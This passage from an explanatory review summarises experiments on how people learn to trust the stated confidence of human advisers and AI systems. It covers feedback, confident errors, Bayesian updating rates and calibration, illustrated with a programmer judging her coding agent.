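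In the second study, Sah and colleagues varied how easily 377 people could find out whether the adviser had been right. Some were told for free after each of five photographs, some were never told, and others could pay one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

| | Free feedback | Costly feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of accurate advisers | 4.34 | 3.35 | 3.34 |
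| Rating of inaccurate advisers | 2.69 | 3.06 | 3.40 |
| Movement towards confident advisers' advice | 72% | 77% | 93% |
| Movement towards unconfident advisers' advice | 63% | 54% | 60% |

With free feedback, the results largely matched those of the first study, and the difference in influence between confident and unconfident advisers was not reliable. Without feedback, participants could not tell good advisers from bad ones, and they rated confident advisers higher and followed them much further. They showed some caution in their ratings, giving a confident adviser of unknown accuracy 3.54, compared with 4.41 for one they had seen to be right. But they followed both advisers' advice equally closely, so trust ratings alone would have understated how much they relied on the adviser of unknown accuracy.

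When participants had to pay for feedback, 56% never bought any. They moved 83% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 42% of the way towards that of unconfident ones. Among participants who bought feedback, the adviser's confidence made no difference. Participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

Participants with a confident adviser also bought feedback on fewer photographs, about 13% compared with 32% for those with an unconfident adviser. If they took 95% at face value, they would have seen little reason to check. But they would have learned much more from a miss at 95% than from a miss at 30%, so overconfidence can persist by discouraging the checks that would reveal it.

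Even free feedback does not always expose overconfidence. Price and Stone (2004), who named the confidence heuristic, showed participants two advisers who predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. The advisers always made the same prediction and were right 18 times out of 24, but one stated a confidence 15 points higher, and participants still preferred that adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had little incentive to concentrate and because the more confident adviser looked more accurate on most individual trials.

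Price and Stone also suggest that the gap may have been too small to notice, and the earlier calculations support this. If the moderate adviser's confidence averaged 75%, matching the results, the other adviser's averaged 90%. An ideal observer would need about 32 outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 that 90% was too high. After 24 outcomes, the odds would typically be about 9 to 1. Their result is therefore compatible with people learning from outcomes, but too slowly for 24 trials to change their preference.

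### How advisers gain and lose a reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger studied how advisers' reputations change with experience in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Three studies measured how much weight people gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. This unevenness isn't necessarily a bias, and neither is the programmer's strong reaction to a confident miss.

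People in these studies also gave advice less weight than their own opinions. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, explains that they could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. In a later study, Yaniv asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, then showed them another student's estimate for each. On average, they moved only 27% of the way towards it. In a sample question about when the Suez Canal opened, the student guesses 1905 and the adviser guesses 1830. Moving 27% of the way gives 1885, while averaging the two guesses gives a date within two years of the correct one, 1869.

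Yaniv attributes the discount to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not for an adviser's. The students received no feedback and the adviser changed with each question, so they could not have learned the discount from the advisers' records and instead applied a fixed discount to each single piece of advice. Sah's participants, who believed that their advisers had seen better photographs, moved 71% of the way toward the advice on average in the first study. How much people discount a new adviser therefore seems to depend heavily on what they think the adviser knows.

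The order of successes and failures also affects an adviser's reputation. In an experiment on financial advice with real incentives, *First Impressions Matter* found that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad than advisers who did the reverse. A Bayesian would not favour an adviser for starting well, whether she thought the adviser's quality was fixed or changing. The paper also showed that advisers could manipulate clients' opinions of them through the order and difficulty of the topics. An AI agent that happens to get its easiest tasks first might gain the same advantage.

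### Building trust without feedback

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung asked how people judge advisers when they never learn the right answer. They proposed that people treat agreement with their own judgement as evidence that an adviser is accurate, and give it more weight when they are surer of that judgement. Someone who is certain she is right can conclude that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, but she learns almost nothing from disagreement when she is guessing.

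Suppose a question has two possible answers, the participant is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

| Participant's chance of being right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
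|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |

If a participant is right 70% of the time and counts how often each adviser agrees with her, two advisers whose accuracy differs by 20 points will differ by only 8 points in their rate of agreement. By the earlier method of calculation, she would need about 225 exchanges to tell the weaker adviser from the stronger one at odds of 20 to 1. With feedback on each answer, she would need about 29. Giving more weight to the questions she is sure about recovers some of the lost evidence.

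In the experiments, participants briefly saw two boxes of dots and judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time. Participants stated their confidence, heard from one of several computer-generated advisers, and could then change their answer. About half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others received no feedback on individual answers.

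The first experiment had 46 participants, half of whom received feedback. Each participant met each of four advisers about 100 times. Two advisers were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%. All four said "I'm sure" half the time, but only one adviser at each level of accuracy was always right when sure. Both groups were more influenced by the more accurate advisers and by those whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Without feedback, participants' ratings of the advisers' competence followed the same pattern, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups, although with 23 people in each they could easily have missed a moderate one.

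These advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own. In a second experiment, also with 46 people, the researchers varied accuracy and agreement separately. The table shows what each adviser would do over ten trials in which the participant was right seven times.

| Adviser | Right | Agrees with the participant | Corrects the participant's three mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 8 | 8 | 1.5 |
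| Accurate, often disagrees | 8 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Inaccurate, often disagrees | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |

Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent, whether or not the advisers were accurate. Sharing a participant's mistake raised an adviser's rating, and correcting one lowered it. Accuracy still slightly affected how far participants followed the advice. With feedback, accuracy affected ratings more than agreement did, but agreement still raised them somewhat.

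The same thing could happen to the programmer. If she and her agent both misunderstand how a database handles missing values, every faulty fix based on that mistake will look right to her. Her trust will grow with each one until independent evidence, such as a failed test, shows that both were wrong.

The third experiment, which included the bias-sharing adviser described earlier, tested whether participants' confidence affects what they learn from an adviser's agreement. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often. When participants were right, the bias-sharing adviser agreed more often if they were sure, and the "anti-bias" adviser agreed more often if they were unsure. A learner who tracked only how often advisers agreed, or only how often they were right, would trust all three equally.

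Without feedback, the bias-sharing adviser's lead over the unbiased adviser was reliable, but its lead over the anti-bias adviser was not. With feedback, participants rated the anti-bias adviser highest, perhaps because it supported them when they needed it. The results support the idea that people weight agreement by confidence, but they are not conclusive because the analysis included only 48 people and one comparison was not reliable.

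Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of agents that advised one another and learned whom to trust. Without feedback, trust followed accuracy as long as errors were independent, but agents that shared biases came to trust each other more than they trusted outsiders. This did not happen when feedback was available. Adding more reporters to a shared reputation would not help such a group if each reporter judged success by agreement.

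### From human advisers to AI agents

Because the researchers set confidence and accuracy separately, these experiments can show that confidence itself changes how much people trust an adviser. Confidence and skill often go together in real advisers, so their effects are hard to separate by observation alone. Using computer-generated advisers also let the researchers control the record each participant saw. Some later experiments use the same designs with advisers that participants believe to be AI.

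However, the advisers' records were very different from an ordinary agent's. The witness experiments showed participants one error, and Sah's advisers were always right or always wrong while feedback was available. Five tasks with the programmer's agent would typically include one or two failures, which is weak evidence of overconfidence. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants saw much longer records, but the researchers combined the data from all the blocks after finding no notable change over time. None of these results therefore measures how quickly people learn that "90%" means 70%.

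People may also judge a human adviser on more than likely accuracy. Pozzi and Mazzarella describe expressing confidence as a commitment that puts the speaker's reputation at risk. When a confident witness turns out to be wrong, a lower credibility rating could reflect both a new estimate of the witness's accuracy and blame for breaking that commitment. Users might blame software less, so an overconfident AI agent would lose less trust than an overconfident person. Or they might react more strongly because they expect software not to make mistakes.

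Agreement may also be stronger evidence of accuracy when the task is open-ended. A participant choosing between two boxes will often agree with a poor adviser by chance, but two programmers who make independent mistakes will rarely write the same wrong fix. If their mistakes come from the same false assumption, though, their agreement is just as misleading.

Finally, participants could assume that each witness or adviser remained the same person throughout, whereas an AI agent can change without its user knowing.

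## Experiments on learning an AI's confidence signal

The experiments on human advisers show that people penalise overconfidence when they notice it, but they don't measure how fast people learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers measured that learning trial by trial with an AI. In each of 50 trials, a participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour the AI judged most common and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. She had to say whether the AI was right, and immediately learned whether her judgement was correct. Each correct judgement earned one cent. The dot counts were equal, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful information.

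Li and Steyvers randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of an AI, which differed in how their confidence related to their accuracy. The AI was right half the time, so participants who always or never trusted it would score 50%.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
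|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. By then, they also recognised 92% of its right answers and judged its answers about as accurately as the standard version's.

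People became more sceptical of the overconfident AI and more trusting of the underconfident one, so they must have learned something about the particular AI they were using. General practice at the task cannot explain this improvement, and a listener with a single-turn model would not have improved.

### A curve that moves after each outcome

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with the log-odds curve introduced earlier, which converts the AI's stated confidence *c* into the participant's estimate *v* of the chance that it is right:

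log-odds of *v* = *b* + *w* × log-odds of *c*

The first term, *b*, is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate at every level of confidence. The second, *w*, is confidence sensitivity, or how much the estimate changes with stated confidence. Someone who accepts the AI's stated confidence as is has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. On average, participants started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69.

After each trial, the participant compares the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with her estimate. The difference is the prediction error δ, and it changes both terms:

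new *b* = *b* + α<sub>b</sub> × δ

new *w* = *w* + α<sub>w</sub> × δ × log-odds of *c*

The learning rates α<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>w</sub> set the size of each step, and each has one value for right answers and another for wrong ones. Psychologists call this kind of update a Rescorla–Wagner rule, after a theory of conditioning from the 1970s.

Suppose a participant with the average starting values meets the overconfident AI, which says it is 60% confident and turns out to be wrong. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405, so her estimate that the AI is right has log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.405, or 0.88, which is a 71% chance. The prediction error is 0 − 0.71 = −0.71. For wrong answers in this condition, the average fitted rates were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for confidence sensitivity. Her baseline trust therefore falls by 0.46 × 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.27, while her sensitivity falls by only 0.01.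 If the AI says 60% again, she will give it a 63% chance of being right.

Next, suppose the AI reports 90% confidence and is right. The fitted rates for right answers were 0.29 and 0.55, so this outcome mostly changes her sensitivity.

| | *b* | *w* | Her estimate when the AI says 60% | Her estimate when the AI says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.69 | 71% | 89% |
| After a wrong answer at 60% | 0.27 | 0.68 | 63% | 85% |
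| After a right answer at 90% | 0.32 | 0.85 | 66% | 90% |

After two trials, she trusts "90%" slightly more than at the start and "60%" less. The gap between the two has grown from 18 to 24 points, so she has begun to learn which reports to trust more, as well as how far to trust the AI overall. The learning rates do not shrink with experience, so her curve never settles completely, like the discounted counts described earlier.

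Fifty such trials changed the curve a great deal. The next table compares the average participant's curve for the overconfident AI with how often the AI was right, calculated from the distributions that generated its confidence.

| Stated confidence | AI actually right | Estimate at the start | Estimate after 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost never | 65% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% | 71% | 32% |
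| 70% | 26% | 77% | 62% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% | 88% |
| 90% | almost always | 89% | 99% |

This AI was overconfident by about 19 points on average, close to the figure for the programmer's agent, but it was almost always right when it said 90%. Participants had to find the confidence level below which its answers were worthless. No condition in this experiment tested whether people can learn that "90%" means 70%, as the programmer has to.

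The fitted curves also describe choices more directly than beliefs. Participants never stated a probability, so the model treats the share of "correct" answers at each confidence level as the participant's estimate. Someone who thought the AI had a 65% chance of being right would maximise her bonus by answering "correct" every time, but the model would put her belief at nearly 100%. The model matched 75% of individual choices, which is good evidence that people's decisions changed with prediction errors but weaker evidence about the probabilities they had in mind.

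The learning rate for baseline trust was higher after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29) with the overconfident AI, but higher after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14) with the underconfident AI. Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the most informative errors, which fits the earlier point that a confident wrong answer is strong evidence. But participants did not know at the start which AI they had, so they could not have chosen suitable rates in advance. The difference may partly come from fitting a straight line with constant rates to a more flexible kind of learning.

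### When high confidence means a wrong answer

People had the most trouble with the reversed AI, which was usually right when it sounded unsure. Li and Steyvers classified people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. Non-learners made up 44% of the reversed group and less than 15% of each of the other groups. These shares are approximate, since someone who guessed on all 20 trials would still have about a 13% chance of scoring above 60%.

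Both learners and non-learners began by assuming that higher confidence meant a better answer. By the end, learners had an average sensitivity of −2.15, so their estimates fell as the AI's confidence rose. The non-learners' average was 0.01, which means they had stopped using the AI's confidence without learning that higher confidence meant a worse answer. Their baseline trust changed about as fast as the learners' did, but after a wrong answer their sensitivity changed only about a thirtieth as fast.

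Ignoring stated confidence is a serious mistake with a reversed AI, which is more confident when it is wrong, but it is sensible when an AI's confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, as was nearly true of Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its own coding work.

### Five confident errors in sixty questions

The AI in Li and Steyvers' experiment behaved the same way throughout. An earlier experiment, reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), tested what happens when a well-behaved AI goes wrong briefly and then recovers. Participants each saw 60 questions with an AI's answer and its confidence. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10¢ on their judgement, and then learned the outcome. The questions were about fictional facts or lacked essential information,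 so participants could not work out the answers or look them up.

In its normal mode, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The control group saw only this mode. A second group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. A third group saw the same sequence, except that the five answers after the first ten questions were right and given with only 10% to 40% confidence.

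The control group bet 7¢ on average and judged 89% of answers correctly. The group that saw confident errors bet 5¢ and judged 78% correctly. After the five unusual questions, the control group earned 5.2¢ per question, the group that had seen confident errors earned 4.0¢, and the group that had seen hesitant right answers earned 4.2¢. Underconfidence reduced bets much less than overconfidence did, but it reduced earnings almost as much.

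Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. Earnings in the table run from question 19 onwards.

| Confident errors | Participants | Total earnings | Average bet, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 207¢ | 6.6¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 27 | 188¢ | 6.2¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 39 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
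| 5 | 30 | 158¢ | 5.4¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 30 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 30 | 118¢ | 5.6¢ | 72% | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single confident error was not statistically reliable. With more than five errors, bets stopped falling but judgements got worse. Multiplying average bets by average accuracy suggests that smaller bets caused most of the loss after five errors, while worse judgements caused most of it after nine. The groups were small, and the nine-error group saw its last confident error just before the count of earnings began, so the table probably exaggerates the difference in lasting harm.

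After five errors, people's judgements largely recovered but their bets did not. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe this as lasting damage to trust, but some of the caution was reasonable. By the end, a participant in the five-error group had seen about 14 right answers and five wrong ones with a stated confidence of 70% or more. If she counted them, she would expect such answers to be right about 74% of the time. Someone in the control group would have seen no errors at that confidence. To regain full trust, she would have had to decide that the five errors came from a temporary fault, which nobody told her. A user who sees an agent fail badly for a day has the same problem if its developer never explains what went wrong.

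Bets also depend on attitudes to risk. Each bet could win or lose the same amount, so someone who cared only about average winnings would bet the full 10¢ whenever she thought her judgement more likely right than wrong. Even the control group bet much less than 10¢. A smaller bet therefore shows that a person relied on the AI less, but not how far her estimate of its accuracy fell.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads from one type of question to another. They gave 62 people a mixture of trivia and mathematics questions, with confident errors in only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94¢ on the affected type and 0.53¢ on the other, so people distinguished between the types, but more than half of the drop carried over. Whether distrust of an agent should spread depends on the cause of its errors, since one false assumption may affect only its database work while a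 faulty update may affect everything it does.

The researchers also trained statistical models to predict each bet. A model that used only the AI's current confidence was wrong by 2.9¢ on average, while the same kind of model with a summary of the participant's history was wrong by 2.0¢. Most of this improvement came from the participant's own average bet so far. Since some people simply bet more than others, the improvement is weaker evidence for a reputation model of trust than it seems. For predicting whether the participant would accept the answer, history raised the model's accuracy only from 81.8% to 82.8%. A recurrent neural network, which can retain the order of events, reached 85.0%.

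### When people do not notice

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that people were much less aware of miscalibration. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

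After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI answered correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. Most participants thought the AI was well calibrated.

Participants then judged 30 more photographs, again without feedback. Those with the overconfident AI switched to its wrong answers at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for those with the calibrated AI. Those with the underconfident AI more often failed to adopt its right answers. The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5.

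In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues gave feedback on each practice photograph and reported the AI's overall accuracy afterwards. This time 74% recognised overconfidence and 76% recognised underconfidence. However, the researchers had also told participants beforehand which kind of AI they had, so the result shows that most people remembered what they had read. It does not show that they could have discovered it from ten outcomes.

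Knowing about the overconfidence did not clearly help. People followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not reliably different from 7.2. They also rated the AI's predictions as less trustworthy (4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment), although its accuracy was still 70%. They seem to have taken its overconfidence as a sign of poor ability. The programmer would make the same mistake if she learned that her agent's "90%" meant 70% and then stopped giving it jobs for which 70% was good enough.

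In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants again answered first, then saw advice from a simulated AI that described itself as slightly, moderately or highly confident. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% alone. The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated on a puzzle if it was high and the advice was right, or low and the advice was wrong. Advice raised accuracy by 20 points on the eight calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the seven miscalibrated ones.

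This is good evidence that people rely on confidence, since following confident advice more than hesitant advice would help them when the confident advice is right and hurt them when it is wrong. It is weak evidence about whether they can tell a calibrated AI from a miscalibrated one, because every participant saw both kinds of advice from the same AI. With eight puzzles of one kind and seven of the other, the AI's confidence was almost no help in predicting whether its advice was right, and an ideal learner would have ended up ignoring it. All participants saw the puzzles in the same order, so the study cannot show whether anyone began to ignore it.

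Participants rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful than the miscalibrated advice (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy. But the two kinds of advice were for different puzzles, so people may instead have found some answers easier to check.

### Why people learned in one experiment and not in another

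Li and Steyvers' participants learned quickly, but most participants in the first experiment by Li and colleagues noticed nothing. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Outcomes shown | Exchanges | AUROC of the AI's confidence | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | After every trial | 50 | Nearly 1 | No |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues, control group | After every question | 60 | 0.96 | No |
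| Li and colleagues, first experiment | Never | 10 before the survey | Not reported | Yes |
| Fregosi and colleagues | None described | 20 | Close to 0.5 | Yes |

The amount of evidence available probably explains most of the conflict between these results. Li and Steyvers made right and wrong answers so easy to separate that an ideal observer could judge 97% of them correctly. An ideal observer choosing between people's average starting curve and the overconfident AI's true pattern would reach odds of 20 to 1 after about six trials, by the method used earlier for the programmer. In the study by Li and colleagues, the overconfident AI stated 80% confidence on average and was right 70% of the time. Telling those two rates apart at the same odds takes about 106 outcomes. Ten outcomes would typically give odds of only 1.3 to 1, and participants in the first experiment did not see even those.

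Participants could instead compare the AI's answers with their own opinion of each photograph. On similar photographs, people without help were right 65% of the time. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would agree with an AI that was right 80% of the time on about 56% of photographs, and with one that was right 70% of the time on about 51%. Telling those two rates of agreement apart would take roughly 650 photographs, so participants' failure to notice the difference doesn't show that they reasoned poorly. The more telling result is that most of them assumed the AI's confidence was accurate with so little evidence.

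Feedback made a large difference in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). People discussed five two-choice questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When they got feedback after each conversation, they relied 67% of the time on an assistant that had always been right and 21% of the time on one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had learned nothing useful about whether their assistant was reliable.

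The researchers' design helps explain why some people can learn without feedback, although they did not vary the assistant's stated confidence. In the first four conversations, both assistants agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not use agreement to tell which one was reliable. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, agreement did carry information about accuracy. Across the groups with and without feedback, an adviser's "I'm sure" influenced people more than "I think", and this difference was larger for advisers whose confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

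Having an answer of one's own may also make learning harder. Li and Steyvers' participants had only the AI's confidence to attend to and only had to judge whether the AI was right. A programmer reviewing a fix also has to understand the code, and she may remember whether the fix was correct but not how confident the agent was. No experiment described here varied only whether people gave their own answer, so the size of this effect is unknown.

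The studies also used different measures. Li and colleagues asked participants to identify what was wrong with the AI, while Li and Steyvers observed participants' choices. Someone might learn to reject answers given at 60% confidence without ever concluding that the AI is overconfident.

The conditions that made learning fast are mostly missing for users of current coding agents. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested expressed confidence that barely differed between good and bad work, so even a user who saw every outcome could not learn to spot the agents' mistakes the way Li and Steyvers' participants did.

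### When exaggerated confidence improves decisions

If people use confidence imperfectly, an AI that reports accurate probabilities may not lead them to the best decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this with four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes from census data. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions, saw advice after each answer, and could then revise it. The researchers told them the advice was about 80% accurate but gave no feedback on individual questions.

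People changed their answers by at least a small amount only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one neural network to predict when people would do so and another to predict by how much. They then used the networks' predictions to search for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The change multiplied the advice's log-odds, which are zero at 50%, by one number and added another. With a multiplier of 1 and an added amount of 1, for example, advice at 60% would appear as 80%, and advice at 90% as 96%.

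The best version exaggerated the advice's confidence. When the researchers tested it on new participants, it raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a British sample, which did the painting and city tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the exaggerated advice than with the original.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that overconfidence reduced the benefit of advice on a similar city task, also without feedback. The results probably differ because the advisers differed in quality. In Vodrahalli's city task, the advice was 87% accurate and people alone were right about 71% of the time. If the errors were independent, the advice would be right in 73% of disagreements, so pushing people to follow it would usually help. In Li's study, the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%. Under the same assumption, when they disagreed, the AI would be right about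 50% of the time and the person about 40%, with both wrong in the rest. Pushing people to follow that advice would help little, and it could do harm if it overrode good judgements. Vodrahalli and colleagues also found larger improvements on the two tasks where the advice was more accurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues did not measure how people's responses to advice change over time. They assumed that each person responds the same way throughout, though they acknowledge that people may adapt. Dhuliawala and colleagues say that their own results therefore do not contradict the benefit Vodrahalli found. Vodrahalli's study measured how a given confidence display affects people who never learn the outcomes, while Dhuliawala's measured how people respond after seeing the AI make confident errors.

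The benefit might fade, because Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct this kind of distortion, a linear change in log-odds. A user who saw the outcomes could gradually learn that "80%" meant 60%, which would cancel the benefit. She might also overcorrect, since each error would come with more confidence and reduce her trust more. Neither study tested exaggerated but helpful advice over a long run with feedback, so it is not known which effect would be larger.

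An AI that understates its confidence can help people judge their own uncertainty. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were of a type that can indicate cancer. They practised on 100 images with feedback, then made another 100 estimates, seeing an AI's prediction after each one, and finally worked alone. The AI was about 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious. Another saw calibrated probabilities, which were therefore more extreme, and a third saw only its verdicts.

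Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated when working alone. The group's calibration error, the component of the Brier score described earlier, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. At first, these novices gave probabilities that were too extreme for people who were right about 70% of the time. They became more cautious overall, but they did not get better than the other groups at telling which images were hard. The calibrated AI's confidence matched its own accuracy, which made it a poor example for people who were much less accurate. The experiment measured people's confidence in themselves, so it does not show whether they also learned that the cautious AI deserved more trust than its probabilities implied.

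## Experiments on how fast beliefs about AI accuracy change

Li and Steyvers showed that people can learn what an AI's confidence score means, but they had to infer beliefs from participants' choices. Biswas and colleagues asked participants directly what they believed. In their experiment, 240 American adults used the same AI assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The assistant did not state its confidence. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten trials, and task order varied between participants.

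On each trial, participants chose whether to answer the question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had not delegated, so selective feedback could not distort what they learned. They then estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next trial, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment produced 7,200 trials.

### What half the Bayesian rate means

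An outcome should move a firm belief less than a tentative one. To measure how firm each person's belief was, Biswas and colleagues asked three questions before each task: how likely the AI was to be right, what that estimate would be after the AI gave one right answer, and what it would be after one wrong answer. They then found the Beta distribution that matched the person's replies.

Suppose the programmer puts her coding agent's chance of success at 90%. She says that one success would raise this to 92% and one failure would lower it to 72%. If her starting belief has the weight of *n* imagined outcomes, the gap between those two replies is 1/(*n* + 1), so a gap of 20 points means that *n* is 4. From then on, Bayes' rule changes her belief after outcome number *t* by

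(outcome − previous belief)/(*n* + *t*),

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the first fix fails, her belief should fall by 0.9/5, or 18 points. At half the Bayesian rate it falls by 9 points, to 81%. After seven successes and three failures, a Bayesian with her starting belief would be at 76%. She would be at 83% and, with her threshold of 80%, would still be delegating.

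Biswas and colleagues estimate that reported beliefs moved by 0.52 points for every point of the Bayesian step. This estimate excludes more than half of the task blocks because their replies to the hypothetical questions failed a strict consistency check. Looser checks gave estimates of 0.47 to 0.49. The finding that people moved in the right direction but too little is therefore fairly stable, though the exact rate is less certain. Errors in measuring each person's *n* would tend to lower the estimate. The Bayesian benchmark also comes from people's own predictions, so a low rate could partly mean that they had overestimated how much one outcome would affect them.

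### Carry-over between tasks

Participants carried over part of their belief about an AI's accuracy when the same AI was given a new task. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next, or 4 points when estimated by a simpler method. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark because the tasks are unrelated. This benchmark seems too strict, since an AI that fails at grammar may be a weak model in general.

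Some of the 3 to 4 points probably reflects differences between people, because someone who trusts AI in general will report high beliefs in every task, whatever happened in the last one. When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points and was no longer reliable. But this estimate is probably too low. Someone who happens to start her second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it high too, then start her third task nearer her usual level. With only two such starts per person, this can look as if a high finish lowered the next belief.

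The varied task order allows a cleaner test of how much experience carries over from one task to the next. The effect was small. Each 10 points of AI accuracy in the previous task raised people's starting belief about its accuracy in the next task by about 0.9 points. People who had just used the AI at 90% accuracy therefore started about 5 points higher than people who had just used it at 30%.

### How closely delegation follows belief

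When people's belief about the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, their odds of delegating were about 20% higher. At that rate, someone who delegated half the time when she believed the AI was 30% accurate would delegate about three quarters of the time when she believed it was 90% accurate. Delegation thus followed belief much more loosely than it would if people delegated whenever their belief exceeded a fixed threshold.

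Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief matters more than self-confidence, but the difference was modest. With both in the same model, 10 more points of belief went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and 10 more points of self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. People with a general tendency to trust automation started with higher beliefs and delegated more. Adjusting for that tendency hardly weakened the link between belief and delegation, but the experiment did not assign beliefs at random, so something else could still have influenced both.

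### When reported beliefs do not move

An average of half the Bayesian rate could mean that everyone updates half as much as they should, or that people update fully in some trials and not at all in others. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* to distinguish these possibilities. Reported beliefs did not change in 67.3% of trials, and the estimated rate of updating depended heavily on whether they included those trials.

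| Reports included | Updating rate (1 = Bayesian) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Without task blocks best described as never moving | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only reports that moved | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

Selecting only the reports that moved can produce a high rate even if the underlying learning is slow, so the last row doesn't establish that people are nearly Bayesian whenever they update. Suppose a participant's belief moves at exactly half the Bayesian rate, and she rounds her report to the nearest 10. The AI is wrong five times in a row and, for simplicity, the Bayesian belief falls by 8 points each time.

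| Wrong answers so far | Bayesian belief | Her actual belief | Her report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 62% | 66% | 70% |
| 2 | 54% | 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 46% | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Over the five trials, her report falls by 20 points and the Bayesian belief falls by 40, so a researcher who used all the trials would correctly find that she updates at half the Bayesian rate. If the researcher used only the two trials on which her report moved, they would compare drops of 10 points with Bayesian drops of 8 and wrongly conclude that she overreacts.

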